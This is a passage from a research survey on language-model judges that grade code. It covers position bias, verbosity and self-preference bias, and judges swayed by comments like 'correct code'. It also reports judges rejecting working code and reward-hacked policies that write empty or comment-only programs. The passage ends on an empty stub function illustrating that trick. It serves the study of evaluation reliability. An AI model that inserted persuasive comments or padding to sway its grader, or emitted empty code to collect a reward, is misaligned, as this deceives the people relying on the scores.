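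Developers also show their preferences when they choose between two pieces of AI-written code during their work. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) collected about 500 such choices in each of three settings. In *completion*, a code editor offered two completions at the cursor, and the user inserted one. In *editing*, users highlighted some code, described a change and chose between two results. In *chat*, they compared two replies to a programming request. The researchers used a framework called TRACE to measure how well judges predict these choices and to look for the reasons when judges fail.

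These are crowd preferences from real tasks, so they show what users want from an assistant. They don't isolate readability, since a user may have picked code because it worked, was shorter or fitted the rest of the file.

The 13 judges were seven general-purpose language models, four models trained specifically to judge, and two reward models. The general-purpose models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken. In the prompts, Mittal and colleagues asked which response was better, and for completion and chat they listed relevance, accuracy and style as factors to consider. They showed each pair to the language models twice, once in each order, to measure *position bias*, a judge's tendency to change its choice when the candidates swap places.

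The best judges beat chance by 6 to 18 percentage points, but only on the pairs where they kept their choice after the swap. The table shows the judge with the highest accuracy on these stable pairs in each setting.

| Setting | Best judge on stable pairs | Accuracy on stable pairs | Its plain accuracy | Share of pairs that were stable | Highest plain accuracy of any judge | Majority of annotators |
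|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 55.6% | 82% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Editing | Skywork Critic 70B | 56.1% | 32.0% | 57% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 70B | 67.4% | 24.4% | 36% | 57.6% | 70.0% |

A plain accuracy of 24.4% is well below the 50% that guessing between two options should give, probably because a verdict that changed with the order of the options counted as wrong. If so, dividing plain accuracy by accuracy on stable pairs gives the share of pairs that were stable, which is how that column of the table is calculated. Atla Selene 1 gave the same verdict in both orders on only about a third of the chat pairs, compared with 88% for GPT-5 mini, which had the highest plain accuracy in chat.

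Neither measure tells a developer how often a judge would be right if it saw every pair once, in random order. An unstable verdict would then be right half the time. If $c$ is the share of stable pairs and $a$ is the accuracy on them, the overall accuracy would be

$$c\,a+\frac{1-c}{2}$$

For Claude Sonnet 4 on completions, this gives $0.816\times0.681+0.092\approx0.65$. The same calculation would put the best results for editing and chat at about 54% and 64%. With 500 pairs, the standard error is about two points, so even the best editing result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

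Position bias was large even though the prompts told the judges to ignore the order of the candidates. For the judge-trained models, accuracy on stable pairs was 10 to 45 points higher than plain accuracy. The paper's text gives a range of 8 to 24 points for general-purpose models, but its results include a 39-point gap for Llama-3.1-70B in chat. The reward models had no gap because they score each candidate separately. Some judges could read only short prompts. Atla Selene 1's plain accuracy on completions was 47% when the whole prompt fit and 18% when it had to be cut.

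For training, position bias is one of the easier faults to fix. Shuffling the order of the solutions turns it into random noise. Asking the judge twice, once in each order, and treating a changed verdict as a tie removes more of the bias but doubles the number of judge calls. Scoring solutions one at a time avoids it altogether.

The human figures in the table show how well other people could predict the user's choice. Each figure is based on only 30 examples, with 25 correct answers for completion, 20 for editing and 21 for chat. The 95% confidence intervals are therefore wide, at roughly 66% to 93% for completion, 49% to 81% for editing and 52% to 83% for chat. The human answers were also majority votes, which are usually more reliable than one person's opinion, while each judge's answer was a single vote. People probably predict completions better than the judges, but the evidence for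 chat is much weaker.

Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. It reports that humans lead the best judge in editing by 15.9 points, but the accuracies it gives differ by 19.7. GPT-5 mini's plain accuracy in chat is 57.6% in the main results and 32.4% in a comparison with other benchmarks. The overall finding that the judges predicted users' choices poorly still holds, but these inconsistencies are a reason not to rank the judges by differences of a few points.

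For the completion data, Mittal and colleagues kept only cases in which the user accepted the second suggestion, because someone who accepts the first may never have looked at the second. This makes the remaining choices more deliberate, but it also excludes every case in which a user considered both and preferred the first.

High scores on general tests of judges did not guarantee good predictions here. Skywork Critic scored 93.3% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, but ranked only near the middle in plain accuracy on completions and edits. The four models trained as judges were not reliably better than the general-purpose ones either.

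### What judges overvalue and undervalue

To find out why judges and users disagreed, Mittal and colleagues built a rubric. GPT-4o described how the two responses differed in samples of pairs, and three engineers explained their preferences on 30 pairs from each setting. The researchers merged similar points into ten rubric items per setting. GPT-5.1 then marked which response in each pair did better on each item. When its answer changed with the order of the responses, the researchers recorded a tie.

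They fitted one logistic regression to the users' choices and a separate one to each judge's. In outline, each regression estimates

$$\Pr(\text{chooses }B)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_i \beta_i s_i\Bigr)$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if response B does better on item $i$, −1 if response A does, and 0 for a tie. The function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The coefficient $\beta_i$ shows how strongly the item is associated with the choice, so subtracting the users' coefficient from the judge's shows whether the judge gives the item too much weight or too little.

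Averaged over the judges, eight rubric items had significantly different weights from the ones developers gave them. In chat, the judges gave too much weight to detailed explanations of the code and too little to solutions adapted to the user's problem. In completions, they overvalued code that matched the expected logic and undervalued what the rubric calls explicitness and clarity. For example, `user_count = len(users)` is clearer than `uc = len(u)`. The judges also undervalued explicitness and clarity in edits, where the item covers comments as well as names.

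These differences can be large. GPT-5's coefficient for clarity in completions was 0.50 below the users', so if two completions are otherwise equal, its odds of choosing the clearer one are about 0.61 times the users' odds ($e^{-0.5}$). Its coefficient for matching the expected logic was 0.57 above the users', so its odds of choosing the completion that better matches that logic are about 1.8 times theirs.

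In one example, the task was to compute, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a stock price no higher than that day's. One completion handled every day in a single loop. The other set the first day's answer explicitly and started the loop on the second day. The user chose the second completion, but five of the eight judges with stable verdicts preferred the first.

In these results, judges overvalue explanation in chat but undervalue helpful names and comments in completions and edits, so they don't always favor longer text. A length penalty might correct the first error but make the second worse. Judges also differ from one another. In edits, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-70B gave clarity too little weight, while Skywork Critic gave it too much. A developer would therefore have to check each judge on the kind of task it will grade.

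The regressions show associations, so they can't establish that a judge chose a reply because of its explanation. Replies with longer explanations may differ in other ways, and researchers need controlled edits to code to separate the causes. The item scores also come from a language model, which may rate clarity differently than a developer would. The scores were at least repeatable, with a correlation of 0.91 between two scoring runs.

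The coefficients are also hard to compare because less predictable choices produce smaller ones. The users' choices come from many people with different tastes, which pulls their coefficients toward zero. A judge may therefore appear to overvalue explanations partly because its choices are more uniform. This can't easily explain the judges' low weight on clarity, so that finding is more convincing than the one about explanations.

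### Labels from accepted commits

Software projects also record which changes their developers considered improvements. When someone rewrites working code to make it clearer and the project's developers accept the change, the new version is probably easier to read. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) uses this idea in a benchmark of about 8,900 code pairs, about 1,500 of which concern readability and maintainability.

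Nearly all of those 1,500 pairs come from GitHub commits, which are recorded changes to a project's code. Paul and colleagues looked for commits that changed a single file and belonged to a merged pull request. A small classifier picked out likely improvements in style, and several language models then removed changes with mixed or unclear purposes. Another 128 pairs are maintainability fixes that an automatic analyzer verified. A grader scores the two versions of each pair separately and is correct if it gives the improved one the higher score.

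The best earlier model, the reward model Athene-RM-70B, was correct on 75.5% of these pairs. Paul and colleagues trained their own reward models on more than 350,000 code preferences, and the largest, with 32 billion parameters, reached 87.6%. Even their smallest, with 0.6 billion, reached 78.8%.

Models that write out a verdict, which are the most similar to the judges in rubric training, did much worse. A 32-billion-parameter model from Nvidia scored 57.2%, and R3-Qwen3-14B scored 25.0%. Guessing would give 50%, so the lower figure probably reflects ties counted as errors. Paul and colleagues note that scores written as text are coarse, which makes it hard to separate two versions of similar quality.

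The experiments also support asking about one quality at a time. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.1% when the prompt named only readability and maintainability, and 82.5% when it listed all five qualities in the benchmark. The same model scored 62.3% when trained only on examples of correct and incorrect code, so learning to recognize working code was not enough to recognize readable code.

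Their lead over earlier models comes partly from the training data, which included commits that the researchers had collected in the same way as the test commits, although from different projects and earlier dates. Their models could therefore learn what counts as an improvement under this selection process, while the other models could not. No panel of developers rated the commit pairs afterwards, so nobody knows how many would agree with each label.

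A commit label shows that somebody thought the change worth making and that a project accepted it. But the filtering removed unclear cases, where developers often disagree, and language models did much of the filtering, which may have left pairs that other language models find easy. The commits also date from 2019 to 2021, when people wrote nearly all such code. A grader with high accuracy on them can recognize a deliberate cleanup of human code, but in training it has to rank several new solutions by the same model, none of which is a cleaned-up version of another.

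## What controlled edits to code reveal about judges' biases

Researchers can test whether a feature of code changes a judge's verdict by altering only that feature. They edit a program without changing its behavior, for example by renaming a variable or adding a comment, and have the judge grade both versions. A consistent difference between the grades must come from the edit.

A judge may also change its verdict between two readings of the same code, so these experiments need either repeated runs or many programs. Crupi and colleagues took 236 Java and 96 Python functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted and rewrote them without changing what they do, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the rewritten Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. It might also have rejected some of the originals on a second reading, because the researchers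 used only functions it had accepted the first time.

### Edits that should not affect a verdict on correctness

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of edit on programs that people had submitted to coding competitions. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they chose 200 problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They removed the existing comments, made the edits and asked six judges whether each solution was correct.

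The incorrect solutions are needed to tell whether an edit helps a judge understand a program or only makes it more lenient. Better understanding should raise the judge's accuracy on both correct and incorrect solutions, while leniency alone raises it on correct solutions and lowers it on incorrect ones.

Three of the edits add a comment at the top: the words "correct code", a hint that an expert wrote the program, or an admission such as "I'm new to coding". A fourth adds comments that describe the wrong task. The fifth replaces the variable names with random 24-letter strings, and the sixth inserts an unused function. The table shows selected results.

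| Edit | Judge and language | Accuracy on correct code | Accuracy on incorrect code |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct code" | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Python | 64.2% → 82.8% | 80.7% → 65.3% |
| "Correct code" | Llama 3.1 70B, Python | 49.0% → 83.3% | 83.5% → 58.1% |
| Hint of expertise | GPT-4o, Python | 84.7% → 84.6% | 63.1% → 60.8% |
| Admission of inexperience | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, JavaScript | 67.2% → 48.4% | 72.9% → 82.2% |
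| Wrong description of the task | GPT-4o, Java | 86.5% → 59.8% | 63.3% → 78.5% |
| Random 24-letter names | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Python | 79.7% → 84.3% | 63.5% → 51.8% |
| One unused function | GPT-4o, Python | 84.7% → 77.7% | 63.1% → 67.2% |
| One unused function | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Python | 79.7% → 81.6% | 63.5% → 56.8% |

Each figure is based on 200 solutions, so a one-point change represents two solutions and may be chance, but the larger changes are hard to dismiss as chance. With the two-word comment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 34.7% of the incorrect Python solutions, up from 19.3%. Its average accuracy across correct and incorrect solutions still rose slightly, from about 72% to 74%, because it had been too strict before. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would see a small improvement and miss the bias.

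Wrong descriptions of the task had a large and consistent effect, shifting judges' accuracy by 15.3 points on average. Admissions of inexperience shifted it by an average of 5.6 points, random names by 4.3 and a single unused function by 3.1. The edits affected larger models no less than smaller ones. Wrong descriptions shifted GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points and the smaller GPT-4o mini's by 16.1.

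Moon and colleagues then varied the length of the random names, with Gemini 2.0 Flash judging Python code. One-letter names made the judge stricter, but names of two or more letters made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. The researchers suggest that long names may look sophisticated to a judge. Meaningless names may also make bugs harder to find, and a judge that finds no bug accepts the code. Because the names were random at every length, the result does not show that judges prefer descriptive names.

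Asking the judge to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the biases but did not remove them. The average shift fell from 5.2 to 4.2 points on correct code and from 8.4 to 4.1 points on incorrect code. The comment "correct code" still raised acceptance by 8.1 points for correct solutions and 6.7 points for incorrect ones. Asking for test cases also lowered accuracy on unedited code, from 71.6% to about 67%.

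### When names and comments should count

Moon and colleagues' judges graded correctness, where names and comments should make no difference. In a quality rubric they should. A comment that describes the wrong task is a serious fault in code that someone has to maintain, so a readability judge ought to mark it down. A test of such a judge has to establish whether it rewards useful names and comments or merely their presence. Here are three versions of one line:

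```python
PASS_MARK = 50

PASS_MARK = 50  # set the pass mark to 50

PASS_MARK = 50  # retakes use 40, see retake_rules.py
```

The second version's comment repeats the code, while the third's adds something a reader could not have known. A good judge would rate the third version highest and would not prefer the second to the first. The second version's score minus the first's measures how much the judge rewards having a comment at all, and the third's minus the second's measures how much it rewards the comment's content.

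In *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation*, Simões and Venson (2025) used a prompt about readability to have nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, score 12 Java classes from 0 to 100, with ten runs per class. They then removed all the comments, or replaced variable and method names with names of vegetables and spices, such as `potato` and `parsley`.

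Removing the comments had little effect. Across 108 combinations of model and class, 38 scores fell, nine rose and 61 stayed the same. In one class, comments made up 63% of the lines, and seven of the nine models gave it the same score without them. This counts against the idea that judges reward the mere presence of comments. But those comments were the official documentation of a Java library, which many developers would want to keep, so some of these judges may value comments too little. The scores were also coarse enough that they could hide a small effect. Many of the reductions were exactly 11.8%, which is what a drop from 85 to 75 would give.

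The vegetable names lowered almost every score. For one class, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell by 77.8% and GPT-4o's by 28.4%, while an older readability classifier's fell by only 0.7%. The static analyzer SonarQube registered no change in any class. The judges detected a real fault that conventional tools missed. Meaningless names had mostly made judges more lenient under Moon and colleagues' correctness prompt. The difference in prompts may explain the reversal, although the two studies also used different models and different kinds of bad name.

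An extreme edit like this is easy to detect, and judges did much worse with ordinary faults. In *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models damage good programs according to 45 rules. Some rules produce small readability faults, such as single-letter names or unexplained numbers, and others produce larger design faults, such as duplicated code or deeper nesting. Tests confirmed which programs still worked. A programmer with 14 years of experience then checked the scores of all 1,962 programs, on a scale where 5 means ready for use, 4 means working but needing small improvements, and 3 means working but needing restructuring.

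The judges were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with three different grading procedures. One task was to tell the programs that deserved a 5 from working programs that deserved a 3 or 4. The researchers measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

where $TP$ and $FN$ count the clean programs that the judge called clean and damaged, and $TN$ and $FP$ count the damaged programs that it called damaged and clean. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for guessing. The judges scored between 0.05 and 0.15. With 100 clean and 200 damaged programs, a judge that called 10 of each clean would score 0.09. At telling working programs from broken ones, the simplest of the three procedures reached 0.35 to 0.40.

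Harsh grading may explain part of this failure. The repairable programs deserved 2.9 on average, but the most generous combination of judge and procedure gave them 2.4, and the others gave 1.4 to 1.8. A judge that rarely awards a 5 will fail a test that depends on recognizing 5s, even if it ranks clean programs above damaged ones. In GRPO, equal harshness toward every solution would do no harm, because subtracting the group's mean removes it. The judges also had only a general description of quality, and a rubric that named the faults might have helped.

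Simple measures of textual similarity did better on the same task, at 0.25 to 0.33. But they compared each program with a known good solution, and the damaged programs were altered copies of good solutions, so every edit tended to reduce the similarity. A policy in training writes new code that may differ from the reference but be just as readable.

### Verbosity bias

*Verbosity bias* is a judge's tendency to score longer code, comments or explanations higher than their quality warrants. The most direct evidence in code comes from Moon and colleagues, who added unused functions to programs. On Python programs, one unused function made GPT-4o stricter and Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient, and adding more made Gemini more lenient still. With eight unused functions, the programs were about six times as long, and Gemini accepted 89.3% of the correct ones, up from 79.7%. It rejected 46.7% of the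 incorrect ones, down from 63.5%.

The extra functions made the programs look more complex as well as longer, and Moon and colleagues could not separate the two effects. Length alone can't explain the results for single functions, since adding one function biased the two judges in opposite directions. The researchers suggest that one stray function may make a judge doubt that the program is coherent, which offsets the advantage of length.

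*Judging the Judges* (2026), which is not specifically about code, separates length from completeness by either adding filler to a response or cutting it short. A judge grading only on length would prefer the longer version both times, but one grading on quality would prefer it only when the shorter version was cut off. All the judges chose complete responses over truncated ones more often than chance. They differed on filler, with a bias of +0.44 for a Llama model and −0.12 for a Claude model, where positive values favor the padded response. Applying the same length correction to every judge would therefore leave some scoring long answers too high and make others score them too low.

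A claim about a program's length can also affect a judge's verdict. In *Bias in the Loop*, the judges compared a correct program with an incorrect one, and the prompt included a note about each. When a note described the first program as "extended" and "highly detailed", the small model Qwen3-4B became less likely to choose it, which is the opposite of verbosity bias. The model's accuracy fell from 67.5% to 57.6% when the first program was correct and rose from 75.4% to 80.2% when it was incorrect. A note that called the first program a revision "edited for clarity and correctness" made the same model nine to ten points more likely to choose it, whether the program was correct or incorrect.

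These shifts come from a selected set of pairs, because the general-purpose Qwen judge gave a verdict in the required format on only about 44% of inputs. The bias also affected a GPT judge, not only small open models. When the GPT judge had to choose which of two software tests was correct, a note about "rich formatting and engaging trivia" lowered its accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%. The researchers wrote these notes, but a policy could put similar claims into its comments.

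Padding matters in practice because models already write more code than a task needs. Kadam describes SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which coding agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became wordier and its structure deteriorated. Explicit instructions about quality improved the initial code but did not slow the decline. A judge that even mildly prefers longer code would therefore have many chances to reward padding.

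### Familiarity bias

*Familiarity bias* is a judge's tendency to favor idioms common in its training data or its own output. Most of the evidence comes from research on *self-preference*, in which a judge overrates its own text. A judge may also give its own answers higher scores because they are better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares those scores with separate reference judgments.

Code makes such a standard available, because tests can establish what a program does. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned 5,685 tests for 177 programming problems into yes-or-no criteria. Twelve models wrote programs and then judged, without running anything, whether each program would pass each test. The researchers looked at the tests that a program fails and calculated

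$$\text{self-preference ratio}=\frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge marks as passes}}{\text{average share for unrelated models' failures}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The ratio was about 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Most of the other judges also had ratios above 1, but Qwen3 235B's was 0.8.

GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio is high partly because it made few errors on other models' programs. For example, a judge that wrongly passed 0.5% of other models' failing programs and 10% of its own would have a ratio of 20. Mistakes in a strong model's programs may also be harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

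This control doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that GPT-5 may misinterpret a problem in the same way when checking a program as when writing it. It would then miss its own bugs even without a preference for its own style. Shared misinterpretations matter less in grading readability, where a bias would have to act through style. Pombal and colleagues' medical results are more relevant to subjective criteria. In those results, GPT-5 overrated itself by about four points out of 100, and self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe a fault than on those that describe a merit.

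Researchers disagree about whether predictability explains self-preference. They measure it with *perplexity*,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\Bigr)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the judge assigned to the $i$-th of $N$ tokens before seeing it. If every token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. The more predictable a text is to the judge, the lower its perplexity.

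*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) found that most judges rated low-perplexity answers higher, whether or not the judge had written them. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity under that model, so self-preference could result from a preference for predictable text. If so, a judge might also favor a conventional Python loop over an unusual but equally clear one, whoever wrote it.

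Perplexity probably plays some part in judges' biases, but later studies don't support treating it as the main cause. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related less to perplexity than to answer length and the judge's ability to recognize its own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), changing only an item's stated author changed its score, which familiarity with the text can't explain. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge chose between answers in different human languages. Its preferences had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, and it favored English even when the perplexities were equally far apart.

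Crupi and colleagues' results on code are also mixed. Five of their eight judges performed well enough for their biases to be informative. Four of the five showed no preference for their own functions over other models', and GPT-4-turbo showed a negligible one. All eight underrated functions written by people, and the researchers suggest that such code looks less natural to a language model. GPT-4-turbo wrongly rejected 28% of all the correct Java functions. If the human-written functions all pass their tests, it wrongly rejected about 47% of those. Task difficulty may explain part of this gap, because people had solved every task, while the models' correct functions probably came mostly from the easier ones.

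None of these experiments directly tests how a judge treats an unfamiliar coding style. Moon and colleagues chose five widely used languages and left out conventions that belong to a single language. A direct test could use a project whose style guide departs from common practice, for example by requiring explicit loops where most Python programmers would write a comprehension, a one-line way to build a list. The judge would receive the guide and two equally clear versions of a function, one that follows the guide and one in the common style. Choosing the common style would suggest familiarity bias. Five of Wang and colleagues' rules change a program's style without lowering its quality, so they could be used in a similar test without a style guide.

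### Rejecting code that meets its requirements

Judges can also find faults that aren't there. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five judges more than 700 task descriptions, each with a correct and a buggy program, and asked whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the verdict was no. The table shows how often the judges rejected correct programs from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems.

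| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

The judges gave their verdict before the explanation, so the request for an explanation changed their answers, not the explanation itself. The wording of the request may have contributed, because the longest prompt asked for further work only after a "no", which may have suggested that there was something to find.

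The stricter prompts caught some bugs. On another benchmark, MBPP, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix reduced the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451. Some of those rejections may be defensible, because a short task description can be read in more than one way and the benchmark counts only one reading as correct.

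Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 rejections of working code by the reason the judge gave. In 48% of them, the judge claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input that would fail. In 14% it cited a requirement that the task did not contain, in 13% it claimed a boundary mistake, such as `<` in place of `<=`, and in 12% it misread the task. The judges rarely complained about style.

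The researchers then ran both the original program and the judge's proposed fix on tests. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved the same way or failed. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet on HumanEval, this reduced wrong rejections from 46.0% to 8.7% (the same prompt had produced 36.0% wrong rejections in the main experiment). Most of the judges also accepted slightly more buggy programs.

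A readability judge can make similar mistakes, such as failing a function for lacking a docstring when the rubric doesn't ask for one, but running tests can't reveal them. Developers could instead collect code that experienced reviewers agree meets a criterion and count how often the judge fails it. Doing this with and without asking the judge for explanations would show whether the request makes it too strict.

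## Training experiments that reward code with a judge's scores

Researchers could test whether a judge's scores teach a model to write readable code by training one policy with those scores and an otherwise identical policy without them. They would then compare the two policies' code using people, or some instrument other than the training judge, and check that the code differed in more than length. Kadam found no well-documented experiment of this kind among 628 studies dating from July 2021 to October 2026. None of the studies had used a readability reward model for reinforcement learning and then measured readability independently, and none of those on code had controlled for the effect of length on a judge's reward. Reward models that could supply the scores, such as Themis, already exist.

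The search may have missed a study. In a check against selected venues, Kadam's screening caught 77.5% of the relevant work, and 687 of the 1,777 reports due for a full reading could not be obtained. Companies may also train models this way without publishing the results. But the gap is consistent with the rest of the review, where 114 of the 124 training studies measured correctness and only 15 measured any quality other than the one they were training for. Most of them aimed at speed or security.

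Length needs a separate check because a readability reward can rise when a policy merely writes more. Kadam cites research on training from human preferences in which rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement. The original form of GRPO adds another length bias because it divides each solution's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. If a poor solution has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 when the solution is 100 tokens long but −0.0025 when it is 400 tokens long, so training discourages each token of a long poor solution less than each token of a short one. If code grew longer after training with a judge, the cause could be the judge, GRPO or a real need for more explanation. A control run with the same algorithm and no judge would at least show how much GRPO contributes.

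### Judge scores that select training data

Several projects have used a language model's judgments of code quality to choose or label training examples, but not as a reward. Seed-Coder, one of two that Kadam describes, had a language model score code for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability, then trained a small model to imitate those scores and filter pretraining data. Kadam notes that large pretraining projects of this kind report only whether the resulting models write working code, so nobody knows whether the filtering made the models' code more readable.

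The other project, CodeUltraFeedback, collected responses to coding requests from 14 models and had GPT-3.5 judge them. Training on these judgments raised CodeLlama-7B-Instruct's judge score to 7.08, close to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 7.18, and the share of test problems it solved at the first attempt rose from 37.9% to 43.1%. But GPT-3.5 was also the judge in the final evaluation, so a model that had learned GPT-3.5's preferences would score well even if people liked its code no better. The gains were weaker when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge.

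In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance used a judge to guide an agent while it worked. They fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter model to fix bugs in real repositories. At each step, the agent proposed several next actions, the judge scored each from 0 to 4 on four equally weighted rubrics, and the agent carried out the highest-scoring one. The rubrics covered following a recommended workflow, gaining useful information, planning ahead and avoiding errors. The researchers kept a run only if its final patch passed every test. They fine-tuned the model on 500 such runs and compared it with a model fine-tuned on 500 runs filtered by tests alone.

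In a second version, the judge compared stretches of five or seven steps, so it could see what the actions had led to. The step-by-step judge had to choose before the agent ran anything. The table gives results on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

| How the training runs were selected | Tasks solved | Runs that ran tests | Runs with an avoidable error | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 36.6% | 81.7% | 32.7% | 35.2 |
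| Rubrics, 3 candidates per step | 39.3% | 86.9% | 31.3% | 34.3 |
| Rubrics, 5 candidates per step | 42.6% | 87.8% | 27.8% | 32.0 |
| Rubrics, 3 stretches of 7 steps | 40.2% | 89.6% | 28.2% | 33.8 |
| Rubrics, 3 stretches of 5 steps | 40.5% | 87.1% | 27.4% | 33.8 |

The model solved 28.0% of the tasks before fine-tuning. All four rubric versions beat filtering by tests alone, and the agents' behavior changed in the ways the rubrics encouraged. The difference between two of these success rates has a sampling error of about three points. The six-point gain from five candidates is therefore suggestive on its own, but the smaller gains are convincing mainly because they are all in the same direction.

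The rubrics may not explain the whole gain. The judge's input also included the project developers' patch, which showed the files and lines the agent needed to find. A judge with that patch and no rubrics might have picked many of the same actions, and the comparison with test-only filtering can't rule this out.

Huang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a stronger starting model, which solved 48.0% of the tasks, compared with 43% for the judge. Filtering by tests lowered the model's score to 46.8%, and filtering with the rubrics raised it to 50.6%. The researchers conclude that a judge can guide a model stronger than itself. This is plausible because recognizing a useful step is easier than finding one, especially when the judge can see the answer. But the 3.8-point gap between the two filtering methods is only 19 tasks, which could be chance.

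The main limitation for studying readability is that the judge graded the steps the agent took. For example, it preferred opening the first 400 lines of a file to opening the first 200, because the agent got more information in one step. Nobody graded the names or structure in the finished patch, or measured them afterwards. The method also gives a policy little chance to learn a judge's weaknesses, because the judge chooses among actions the model already proposes and the model is then trained once on the selected runs. In reinforcement learning, the policy would keep changing in response to the scores. Huang and colleagues leave that to future work.

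### Checklists written for each repository

Raghavendra and colleagues had a model explore the repository and write grading criteria, then used those criteria to score the finished patch. They measured how well such scores pick out a working patch, which is a useful first test of a possible reward.

Two smaller models each produced 16 patches for every task in SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rubrics and gave each criterion a weight from 1 for "nice to have" to 3 for "must have". GPT-5 then marked each criterion as met or unmet, without running the code, and the researchers submitted the patch with the highest score.

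| Way of choosing among 16 patches | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Tests written by an agent | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to an agent's own patch | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| A judge's overall verdict | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Repository checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

For Qwen3-32B, a perfect choice would score 28.8 points higher than a random one. Choosing by the checklist achieved a little over 60% of that gain, and choosing by a judge's overall verdict achieved half.

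Exploring the repository made the criteria more specific. From the issue description alone, the model wrote that a patch should target the parser's code for relational operators without touching other operators. After searching the files, it named the method to add and the class to put it in. When the checklists were written without access to the repository, the share of tasks solved was 4.0 percentage points lower with Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 points lower with Qwen3-Coder's.

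When GPT-5 marked 100 of Sonnet's criteria five times each, its answer changed on only two. Sonnet wrote just over 20 criteria per task, so grading a training group of 16 patches would take some 320 verdicts, of which about six would be unstable at that rate. The weaker Qwen3-32B wrote less clear criteria, and the judge changed its answer on 9% of them. Writing a checklist cost about 25 cents per task, and grading a patch cost about 0.3 cents. A training run could reuse each checklist whenever its task came up, so the larger expense would come only once per task.

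Specific criteria could also be harmful as a reward. The human-written patches for these issues all pass the tests, but they scored 0.82 on average under Sonnet's checklists. They lost points most consistently on the criteria about which files to change, because a checklist could require a change in one location when the developers had made it in another. If the scores are used only to choose among finished patches, such a criterion may keep a good patch from being selected. If they are used as a reward, it would train the policy to guess where the rubric writer expects the change.

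Raghavendra and colleagues leave training on the scores to future work. They say that problems such as reward hacking, a policy that changes during training, and the difficulty of crediting individual steps need to be solved first. Readability is only a small part of their checklists, so a patch could score well and still be hard to read.

### What happens when a reward ignores correctness

More evidence comes from reinforcement learning with *static analyzers*, programs that look for faults in code without running it. A much-repeated finding, which Kadam attributes to the paper on REAL, a training method by Yao and colleagues, is that a model rewarded only for quality learns to write empty code or nothing but comments. REAL's quality reward came from program analysis, not from a language model. The part for maintainability was MyPy, a tool that checks whether a Python program uses data types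 consistently. An empty program contains no type errors, so it gets a perfect score.

Yao and colleagues therefore combined the quality reward with tests, and a further experiment confirmed that the quality reward alone made programs safer but less likely to work. Adding tests did not remove the conflict completely. On one security benchmark, REAL scored 0.76 for working code, while a model given ordinary fine-tuning on examples scored 0.87. Kadam similarly reports that penalties from an analyzer pushed small models toward shorter programs. PurpCode, a paper on a security method, reports that its models learned that writing no code is always secure.

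Would a judge fall for the same trick? It would probably notice that a file was blank. But many readability criteria describe faults to avoid, and a program that does nothing avoids most of them. Here is another answer to the exam-score task:

```python
def count_passing(scores):
    """Return how many scores are 50 or higher."""
```

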